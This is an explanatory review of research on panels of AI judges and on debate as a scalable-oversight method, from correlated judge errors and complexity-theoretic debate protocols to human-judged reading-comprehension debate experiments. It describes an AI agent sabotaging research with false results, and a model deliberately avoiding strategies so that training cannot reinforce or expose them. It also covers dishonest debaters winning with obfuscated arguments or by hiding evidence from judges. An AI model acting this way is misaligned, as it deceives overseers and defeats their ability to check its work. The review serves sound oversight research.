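This is the number of independent judges whose average verdict would vary as much by chance as the panel's does. With five judges and a correlation of 0.7, it is

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.7) = 5 / 3.8 ≈ 1.3.

Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which here is about 1.4.

The effect is larger on a unanimous verdict than on a majority vote. This table shows results for five judges who each answer 70% of two-option questions correctly. The last column uses Yang and colleagues' statistical model, in which some questions are harder than others for every judge.

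| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 84% | 71% |
| All five agree | 17% | 74% |
| A unanimous verdict is right | 99% | 76% |

Correlated judges agree most of the time, and when they do, they are right 76% of the time, compared with 70% for a single judge. Independent judges would rarely all agree, but would almost always be right when they did.

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for repeated samples from one model. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for panels sampled from one MiniMax model, and 0.94 to 0.97 for panels each sampled from a single Qwen3 model. Going from one Qwen3-1.7B judge to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Calculations that accounted for the correlation predicted these panels' accuracy to within two points.

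Panels of different judges do better, though not nearly as well as their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *SynthAVE* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) all measured the correlation between judges' errors:

| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.391 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
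| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.206 | 3.5 |

The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* include the same models with different prompts. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel outperformed every individual judge, which shows that a panel can be useful even when its effective number of independent judges is small.

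Using models from different companies reduces shared errors but leaves many in place. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

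More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. This could limit how much users gain by building panels from the best available models. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the pattern, because accurate models would tend to give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

Shared errors also affect how models grade one another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often stronger when both models came from the same company.

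The average correlation does not show how often all the models are wrong on the same item. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges found a contradiction where there was none.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) used 67 models to examine questions that every model gets wrong, which limit the score any vote can reach. On open-ended questions in mathematics, programming and science, the share that every model got wrong was 2.5 to 8.3 times what the correlations between pairs of models implied. On multiple-choice versions of the science questions, the share was close to zero. One likely reason is that, with so many models and only a few options, at least one model will often pick the right answer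 by luck.

### Sending disagreements to a person

Disagreement between models can be a useful sign that an answer may be wrong, even though agreement is sometimes misleading. A system can accept the answers its models agree on and send the rest to a person. The models have to answer before they read one another's work, because a debate may remove the disagreement.

In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) sampled three answers per question from each of two small models, using 300 questions that required several steps of reasoning.

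| The three answers | Llama 3.1 8B: questions | Llama: vote right | Ministral 3 8B: questions | Ministral: vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 52% | 98 | 74% |
| Two the same | 99 | 43% | 109 | 52% |
| All different | 74 | 16% | 93 | 19% |

Accuracy was lowest when all three answers differed, so disagreement did carry information. From these figures it is possible to work out how many of the wrong votes a person would have seen under two rules:

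| Model and rule | Questions sent to a person | Wrong votes among them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, send if all three differ | 25% | 35% |
| Llama, send if any differ | 58% | 66% |
| Ministral, send if all three differ | 31% | 49% |
| Ministral, send if any differ | 67% | 83% |

Choosing the same number of questions at random would have caught 25%, 58%, 31% and 67% of the errors. Disagreement caught more, but only slightly more for Llama. About 61 of Llama's 179 wrong votes were unanimous and would have reached the user unchecked. A panel drawn from several model families should let fewer errors through, because its members make fewer of the same mistakes.

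Hu and colleagues used disagreement to decide when to hold a debate, rather than when to consult a person. When Llama's three answers all differed, debate raised accuracy from 16% to 35% and made only two right votes wrong. When all three answers were the same, debate corrected 17 votes and made 18 right ones wrong. Those 17 were 36% of the 47 votes that debate corrected in total. The paper's abstract gives this share as 66%, which matches its table only if two-to-one votes count as unanimous.

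Hu and colleagues also tried to detect unanimous errors by asking Llama to criticise its own answer and then keep or change it. Llama changed its answer in all 127 unanimous cases, although about half of the original answers were right, so the changes did not help identify the errors. They suspect that the wording of the prompt may have caused this.

Finding errors that all the models share requires a check that does not depend on the models. A person could verify a random sample of the answers on which the models agreed, much as Kim and colleagues recommend testing model judges against questions with known answers. Someone who checked 50 of Llama's unanimous answers would probably have found about 24 wrong. That would have been a clear reason not to trust unanimity, but it would not have shown which of the other 77 answers were wrong.

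## The case that a judged debate favours the truth

A person can check a sample of answers only if they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Supporters of judge-mediated debate argue that a judge who cannot do this alone can still settle a dispute about an answer if the debaters narrow the dispute to a point the judge can check. Most of the support for this view is mathematical.

### The game proposed in 2018

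In the game Irving and colleagues describe, two debaters, Alice and Bob, receive a question and each state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides who won, following an instruction such as to pick the debater who gave the most useful true information. The debaters train by playing many games. After training, a user can use a debater's opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

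Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, and the judge prefers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport service takes two weeks. The debate follows this one line of objections and replies and leaves out everything else about the two places. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii midway through the debate, she loses, because she has conceded that her first answer was not the best.

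The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis that researchers must test in each setting.

### An experiment with images of digits

"AI safety via debate" tested debate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing a total of four or six pixels to the judge, a small neural network, which then chose between the two digits from those pixels alone.

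Irving and colleagues had trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels. They compared its accuracy on such pixels with how often the honest debater won:

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar must name a digit first | Honest debater wins, liar need not name a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

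Debate helped most when the liar had to commit to one digit at the start. Without that commitment, the liar could change the lie to fit the pixels already revealed.

The experiment was easier for the honest side than a debate in words would be, because debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them. Even so, liars could often pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink. The honest debater could not show the judge an empty space where an 8 would have had a line.

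### Checking a total by halving

A debate about a sum shows how a judge can check a claim that is too large to check directly. In this invented example, Alice claims that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 51,300, but the true total is 51,200. The judge can add two numbers or look up one entry, but cannot add up the whole list.

Alice must first state a total for each half of the list. She gives 25,700 and 25,600, and the judge confirms that these add up to 51,300. Bob knows that each half really adds up to 25,600, so he challenges the first total. Alice then splits that half into two quarters and states their totals, Bob challenges a false one, and so on. After ten halvings, one number is left. The judge looks it up, finds that Alice misstated it, and awards the debate to Bob.

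This works because two true half-totals cannot add up to a false total. Whenever Alice's claim is false, at least one of her next two claims must also be false, so Bob can follow the error down to a single number. If her original total is true, she can state true half-totals every time, and any path Bob chooses ends at a number she has stated correctly.

The judge does ten additions and looks up one number, instead of doing 1,023 additions. Doubling the length of the list adds one more round, so a list of about a million numbers needs 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large number. At the end, the judge only has to test whether one number is prime.

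### What the complexity result proves

Irving and colleagues generalise this idea using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Counting the primes up to a limit fits in PSPACE because a computer can test the numbers one at a time and store only the count, but with a 1,000-digit limit it would never finish in practice.

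"AI safety via debate" proves that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer.

To see why, let *H* be the judge's procedure and *q* the question. If Alice makes one statement *x* and Bob makes one reply *y*, Alice can win exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that there is some *x* for which the judge sides with Alice whatever *y* Bob chooses. Every further pair of turns adds another "there is" and another "for every". It is a standard result that any PSPACE problem can be written as a formula of this kind with polynomially many turns. Optimal play then reveals whether the formula is true.

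The theorem assumes that the judge follows a fixed procedure without mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe the link to real debates as an analogy. They worry that people may favour arguments that fit their existing beliefs, a tendency that later experiments with human judges can measure. Their method also fails for processes that involve chance. If Alice simulates such a process, she can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

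### Obfuscated arguments

In the halving debate, Bob has to know which half is false. A debater with unlimited computing power can always work it out, but a real model may not be able to.

Suppose 1,023 of the numbers on the list are zero and one is not, and calculating any one of them takes a very long time. Alice claims the total is zero. Bob has a quick test that proves it is not, but the test does not show which number is nonzero. Alice then claims that each half of the list adds up to zero. Bob knows one of these claims is false but has to guess which. Finding the nonzero number takes ten such guesses, and his chance of getting them all right is 1 in 1,024, so Alice almost always wins, even though both debaters know she is wrong.

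*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of this problem, which it credits to a 2020 post by Beth Barnes. Let *x* be the product of two very large primes. Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor of *x*. Bob can quickly show that *x* is not prime with the Miller–Rabin test, but the test does not give the factors. To point to the false claim, he would have to factor *x*, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The security of RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

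Changing the judge's instructions does not solve the problem, because the judge cannot tell an obfuscated argument from a correct one. If Bob loses whenever he cannot locate a flaw, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument. If he can win by insisting that there is a flaw somewhere, he can use the same objection against a correct argument. Obfuscated arguments are also a practical concern, since they arose without prompting in the earlier experiments that Barnes described.

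### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by having one debater write out every step of their argument. The honest debater then needs only about as much computation as it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

Their theory divides the judge in two. A simple procedure, the *verifier*, runs the debate and can consult human judgment. Human judgment is an *oracle*, a black box that receives a question and returns yes or no. The simplest version of the protocol has three steps:

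1. Alice writes out the whole computation that leads to her answer, including how a person would answer each question that calls for judgment.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step, consulting human judgment if necessary.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong. Bob can find it by doing the computation himself and comparing the results. If every step is right, he has no error to show the judge.

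The theorem covers any yes-or-no problem that a program can solve in *T* steps by consulting human judgment, with questions of length *l*. For any such problem, there is a debate protocol that always gives the right answer. The honest debater takes O(*T* log *T*) time, and the verifier takes O(*l* log *T*) time and consults human judgment O(1) times. The O means "up to a constant factor", so the number of consultations does not grow with the length of the computation. The protocol requires *cross-examination*, in which the participants can question separate copies of a debater that do not communicate with one another.

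People do not always give the same answer to a question, so a second protocol treats each human response as random. At every step, Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes. The debaters then generate a random number that neither can control, and use it to decide the answer with that probability, so Alice cannot choose the outcomes that suit her. If Bob challenges a step, the verifier collects many human responses to that question and checks whether Alice's probability was close enough.

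Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob challenges her. Alice wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise Bob wins, so nobody has to check the rest of the review.

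The second protocol needs an extra assumption because small errors in the probabilities can add up. If the probability of a yes to each question changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K*δ, for some fixed number *K*. Under this assumption, the honest debater takes O(*K*²*T* log *T*) time, the verifier takes O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) time, and the verifier consults human judgment O(*K*²) times. Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if her claim is true and at most 2/5 if it is false. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the outcome more reliable.

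For a fixed *K*, the number of human responses does not grow with the length of the computation. But by the formula in the published protocol, even *K* = 1 requires millions of responses to a single disputed question. The theorem shows how this number scales, and a practical version would need much smaller constants.

Both protocols require an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. For a piece of software, Alice would have to explain how and why every part of the code works. A model that reaches correct answers by pattern recognition may have no such argument. The theorems also define the right answer by how people would judge each step, so if people consistently misjudge some type of question, the protocol will reproduce their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong on some questions.

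### Letting the opponent be uncertain

The 2025 protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, goes back to breaking a claim into smaller ones but no longer requires Bob to locate the flaw. Alice is the prover, and Bob, the estimator, only has to give reasonable probabilities. The steps are:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives his probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. Alice predicts whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
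3. She breaks the current claim into *q* subclaims that would settle it, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
4. A program calculates what Bob's new probabilities imply about the current claim. Alice gains if they differ from his earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that.
6. In the last round, human judgment settles the remaining claim, and Alice gains or loses according to whether she predicted the direction of Bob's error.

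Alice also receives a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate. The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who eventually exposes an error gains more than she lost earlier.

In the list with one hidden number, Bob is sure that Alice's claim of a zero total is false. He gives each half a 1/2 chance of adding up to zero, and each quarter a 3/4 chance. After ten halvings, a single number is left, and he gives it a 1,023/1,024 chance of being zero. His estimates are consistent throughout. If Alice says that the last estimate is too low, she will usually be right and gain 1/1,024, but once in 1,024 times she will lose 1,023/1,024. She gains nothing on average, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

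However, Bob could give the same probabilities even if every number on the list really were zero. An honest Alice would then gain only 1/1,024 in the last round for exposing his error. The protocol gives a useful signal only for arguments that do not depend so heavily on each subclaim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property *ρ-stability*. It requires that if the answer to each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If a conclusion requires all *q* subclaims to be true, ρ equals *q*. It can be much lower when the conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence. For example, suppose a claim about a drug depends on whether most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

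The main theorem has two parts, for a debate with *d* levels:

- *Completeness.* Suppose that, on at least a share 1 − γ of questions, one of the available strategies lets Alice answer the question and every subclaim correctly, and that her argument is ρ-stable on at least a share 1 − γ. She then has a strategy whose expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions, whatever Bob does.
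- *Soundness.* For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average payoff to at most *P*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *P* is the share of questions she answers correctly. The number η is an error margin that Bob can reduce by using more computation.

Soundness does not require stability, because Bob can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable. An unstable argument may fail even if it is true, so without stability the protocol becomes less useful but not less safe.

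A second theorem, about training, assumes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply. If Alice can answer the subclaims and her arguments are stable on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of questions, then in every approximate equilibrium that is close enough to exact, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so Alice may still win with a wrong answer to a particular question. They also assume that human judgment is correct in the last round. Bob's reply may need far more computation than Alice's strategy. Its size is O(*q*2^(3*q*)*nd*²/η²), where *n* is the length of the question and each operation may consult Alice's strategy. With only five subclaims (*q* = 5), the factor 2^(3*q*) is already 32,768. The proof shows that such a reply exists, but constructing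 it by the proof's method requires the right answers, so training would have to find it another way.

The original version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which depend on the answers to other subclaims. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

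### How much the judge must read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge has to inspect. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits (0s and 1s) that the judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of deciding correctly. The length of the transcript does not matter, because the judge can skip most of it.

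Their method is again to have Alice write out a computation and Bob point to a mistake. The computation takes the form of a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates, each with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the position of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The verifier reads the position, the output and the two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, the position takes log *s* bits (with logarithms to base 2), so

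debate query complexity ≤ log *s* + 3.

A circuit with about a million gates therefore requires the verifier to read 23 bits.

The main theorem is that a problem belongs to PSPACE/poly exactly when its debate query complexity is O(log *n*), where *n* is the length of the question in bits. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE where the computer also receives a fixed set of notes of polynomial length for each question length. The verifier therefore needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits for any problem that an efficient debate can decide. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the verifier must read at least log *n* bits. Random checks hardly help, since a verifier that errs at most a third of the time must still read at least log *n* − 3 bits.

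Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs only about 20 queries for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem is. But their formula gives higher figures for harder problems. If checking the debate takes a circuit with *n*² gates, where *n* is the length of the question in bits, the judge may need to read up to about 43 bits, and with *n*³ gates, up to about 63. These numbers are still very small compared with the length of the transcript.

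This theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the verifier decides, so Bob can always find a false step and obfuscated arguments do not arise. The verifier is a mechanical procedure that reads each bit correctly, so the theorem does not show how long a person would need to understand a disputed step. Researchers do not yet know how many queries a judge needs when the debaters have limited computing power, or when human judgment is a black box.

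### Sampling the evidence

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the stable arguments that prover-estimator debate can handle. Bob now picks subclaims at random instead of estimating probabilities, and the way he samples gives him a good chance of picking a false one.

Suppose that Alice's conclusion depends on whether most of 99 published papers support it, and that she says 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which ones she misdescribed, and have at least a 17/66 chance, about one in four, of finding a false claim. If Alice says that only 50 papers support her conclusion, a single false claim could be enough to reverse it, and Bob's chance could fall to 1 in 50.

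The measure behind this example is *fractional block sensitivity*, which is equivalent to stability. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights that meets this condition. It is 66/17, or about 3.9, in the first case and 50 in the second.

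At each level of the debate, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and answers them. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, she loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate moves to it. After *d* levels, a human judges the last subclaim.

Li and colleagues prove three results:

- *Completeness.* An honest Alice always wins if she can construct an argument with sensitivity of at most ρ at every step and can answer every subclaim in it.
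- *Soundness.* If Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, whatever strategy she uses.
- *Lower bound.* Suppose that every step of an argument has sensitivity of at least ρ and that each path ends in a different question for human judgment. For any checker that consults human judgment *m* times, there is another possible set of human judgments that reverses the right answer but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most *m*/ρ^*d*.

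A single debate may have only a small chance of exposing a wrong answer, so the protocol has to run many times. With ρ = 4 and two levels, that chance is at least 1/16, and 72 debates would expose a wrong answer with 99% probability. Each debate needs at most one human judgment, whereas checking every item would take 9,801 judgments if each claim had 99 subclaims. With five levels, the protocol would need about 4,700 debates, and checking every item would take 9.5 billion judgments. The protocol therefore needs far fewer human judgments, but the number still rises quickly with the depth of the argument.

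The lower bound is that any checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε must consult human judgment at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* times. For 99% reliability with ρ = 4 and two levels, that is at least 16 times. Li and colleagues call their protocol *instance-optimal* because, for each argument, no other protocol of this type can consult human judgment substantially less often.

Li and colleagues' protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They hold for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. Like the earlier protocols, however, it treats human judgment as a black box that correctly answers the last question. Li and colleagues argue that further progress will require dropping this assumption. In other areas of complexity theory, verifiers can be more powerful when the debaters know the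 code that produces the answers, but nobody can read such code for human judgment.

### What a safety case would need besides debate

In a *safety case*, developers give their reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The case addresses the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back a report. The developers then reset the data centre.

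The argument makes four claims: (1) training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, (2) playing it well means giving correct answers almost all the time, (3) the agent will not become much less accurate once it is in use, and (4) the remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster. The theorems on debate mainly support the second claim, and even that one depends on further evidence.

For the first claim, developers need *exploration guarantees*, which are evidence that the agent has not avoided strategies that would earn a high reward. A model might avoid such strategies on purpose so that training does not reinforce them. For example, it might never use a certain counterargument in order to hide it from people. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for this, such as sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward the agent should be able to earn.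 They say nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees. Training can also go wrong without such intent. Irving and colleagues worried that two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies, and that a dishonest one could then start winning.

The second claim requires a protocol that prevents obfuscated arguments from winning. Buhl and colleagues based their outline on prover-estimator debate before it was published, and they did not yet have evidence that the arguments in AI research are stable enough for it. A debate that checks only one branch of an argument may also miss an inconsistency between branches, and prover-estimator debate does not prevent this. For example, Alice could use a word in one sense in one subclaim and another sense elsewhere, and a judge who sees only the final subclaim would not notice.

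The second claim also requires good human input. Random mistakes by judges should cancel out during training, but systematic ones would teach the agent to give wrong answers that people find convincing. Because human time is expensive, an AI model would replace the judges in most debates. Developers would therefore have to show both that people judge the final questions well and that the model predicts their judgments accurately. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest comparing human judgments with known answers in fields such as mathematics, although people who judge well in those fields may not judge well in others.

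The third claim relies on *online training*, meaning that training continues while the agent is in use. Debates would test each of its answers and actions, and developers would retrain the agent at regular intervals. The final report would get a more thorough check, and the company would use it only if it passed several separate debates.

Retraining happens after a mistake, so the fourth claim limits the argument to settings where a few mistakes can do little harm. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as the agent could make it, and they rely on the isolated data centre to limit the damage. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. If a single wrong action could be disastrous, online training would not be enough, and developers would need separate evidence that the agent also behaves well outside training.

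## Debate when the debaters hold evidence the judge cannot see

The theorems on debate assume that the judge answers the last question correctly, so they can't show how well debate works with real people or existing models as judges. In most experiments on this between 2022 and 2024, two debaters who could read a short story argued about it before a judge who could not. Developers have since replaced all the models used, so the scores show only how the methods compared at the time.

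### The hidden-story test

The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension benchmark built from passages of about 5,000 tokens. The question writers had read the whole passage. Annotators with very little time could answer only about half of the questions, while people with time to read properly scored 93.5%.

For debates, experimenters usually pick hard questions about science fiction stories. Most annotators answered these questions wrong when they had 45 seconds with the story, and all answered correctly when they had unlimited time. The experimenters keep only two of each question's four options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

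Debaters can support their case by quoting the story. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had a program compare each quotation with the text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and mark it as verified or unverified. They told judges to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would be unable to tell.

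Withholding the story from the judge imitates a gap in ability between judge and debaters on questions with known answers. It makes any judge, even the best model available, much less able than the debaters to answer the question. It also forces the judge to rely on the debate. Khan and colleagues point out that a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the transcript and work out the answer alone.

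Hiding evidence from the judge imitates a gap in expertise imperfectly. Once an honest debater quotes the decisive sentence, the judge can understand it, whereas a judge of a mathematical proof might see the decisive step and not understand it. Khan and colleagues add that a strong model may know things from its training that it cannot easily cite or have a tool verify.

Hiding the story also reduces the judge's unaided score to near chance. Almost any accurate information will then improve that score, so comparing debate with an uninformed judge is an easy test.

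### Short debates before judges who could skim the story

The earliest experiments with these questions found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers wrote arguments of up to 500 characters. Each argument defended one answer and included one to three quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story and any other material the experimenters gave them.

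The experiment compared three conditions. Workers saw the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with both quotations and arguments. This table gives their accuracy, split by how the experimenters had chosen the wrong answer:

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with little time | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
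| Annotators who had read the story | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both groups | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not help further. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so they could not answer them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore hired ten writers to add counter-arguments. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship carrying human passengers. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer named bounty hunters instead. Both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The quotation was genuine, but the judge still had to decide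 which answer it supported.

The 16 judges in this experiment were the better-performing half of a pilot group. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain if they were unsure.

| What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations, first judgment | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Quotations and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Quotations, second judgment | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
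| Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

Judges did slightly worse with the arguments, though the differences were not statistically significant. When the experimenters penalised wrong answers more heavily, judges abstained more often and gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one, with or without the arguments and counter-arguments.

These judges needed the debaters less than later judges did, because they could look for the answer themselves. The comparison was also stricter. Judges who were shown no arguments still saw the quotations both sides had picked, so the experiment measured only what the arguments added.

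### Human debaters and a story the judge never sees

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the story completely from the judge and let each debate continue until the judge ended it. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. In 91% of debates, judges started by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so they could rarely guess the correct answer from the question alone.

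Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then the judge and the debaters took turns. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. In the consultancies, one person argued for a randomly chosen answer and had twice the space. Michael and colleagues repeated both procedures with GPT-4 in place of the human experts, but kept human judges.

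| Experts and procedure | Sessions | Judge right | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 78–90% |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 65–83% |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 69–87% |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 71–89% |

The intervals are calculated from the number of sessions, assuming that sessions are independent. Debate between people did better than consultancy by ten points, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues added consultancy several months after debates began, so the two procedures were not run side by side. Adjusting for differences between judges left the result barely significant (p = 0.0487).

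The judges also reported probabilities, which the experimenters scored with the formula

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge prolonged the session. A judge who immediately gives each answer 50% scores −1. Debates between people averaged −0.89, but human consultancies averaged −1.24 and both procedures with GPT-4 also scored below −1. By this measure, judges in those three settings would have done better to stop at once and report that they did not know. Long sessions cost them points, and confident mistakes cost them far more. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

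Michael and colleagues read every human session in which the judge chose wrongly. In 52% of the failed consultancies, a dishonest consultant had kept the key evidence from the judge. Judges tried to draw it out with questions, but they could not tell an honest consultant who had no contrary evidence from a dishonest one who was hiding some. In a debate, the opponent solves this problem by quoting the missing passage.

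Some of the failed debates had more than one cause. In 46%, the honest debater did not use the available evidence well. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 25%, the judge ended the debate after one round, before anyone could answer a false claim. These percentages are rough, since they imply only about 25 failures for each procedure.

The researchers expect that as debaters become more skilled, debate will improve and consultancy will get worse. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%, but neither change was statistically significant.

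GPT-4 was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. It often repeated quotations it had already used, and judges may have learned more from a weak argument for the wrong answer than from an honest argument for the right one. An opponent adds little when the consultant's false arguments are this easy to spot.

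### Model debaters chosen for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues used stronger models and tried to make them more persuasive. In their debates, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, writing their arguments simultaneously in each round. Debate and consultancy transcripts were each limited to 900 words.

The experiments used *best-of-N sampling* to find persuasive arguments. A model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument (16 in the main experiments). A second model, which could not see the story, estimated how likely a judge would be to choose the answer after reading each version, and a program kept the highest-rated one. This procedure does not need an answer key, so it imitates some of the pressure that training would put on a debater to please the judge.

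For the final test with people, Khan and colleagues selected 21 judges from 30 recruits. They made 953 judgments on 47 questions. These are the results for both people and models as judges, with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater and consultant:

| Judge | No debate or consultancy | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Humans made about 490 judgments on debates and 470 on consultancies, as estimated from the number of errors. If the judgments were independent, the margins of error would be about three points for debate and four for consultancy. The true margins are larger because many judgments concern the same question. The 60% score for unaided humans came from a separate set of 24 questions, so debate's 28-point lead over that score is less certain than its 10-point lead over consultancy.

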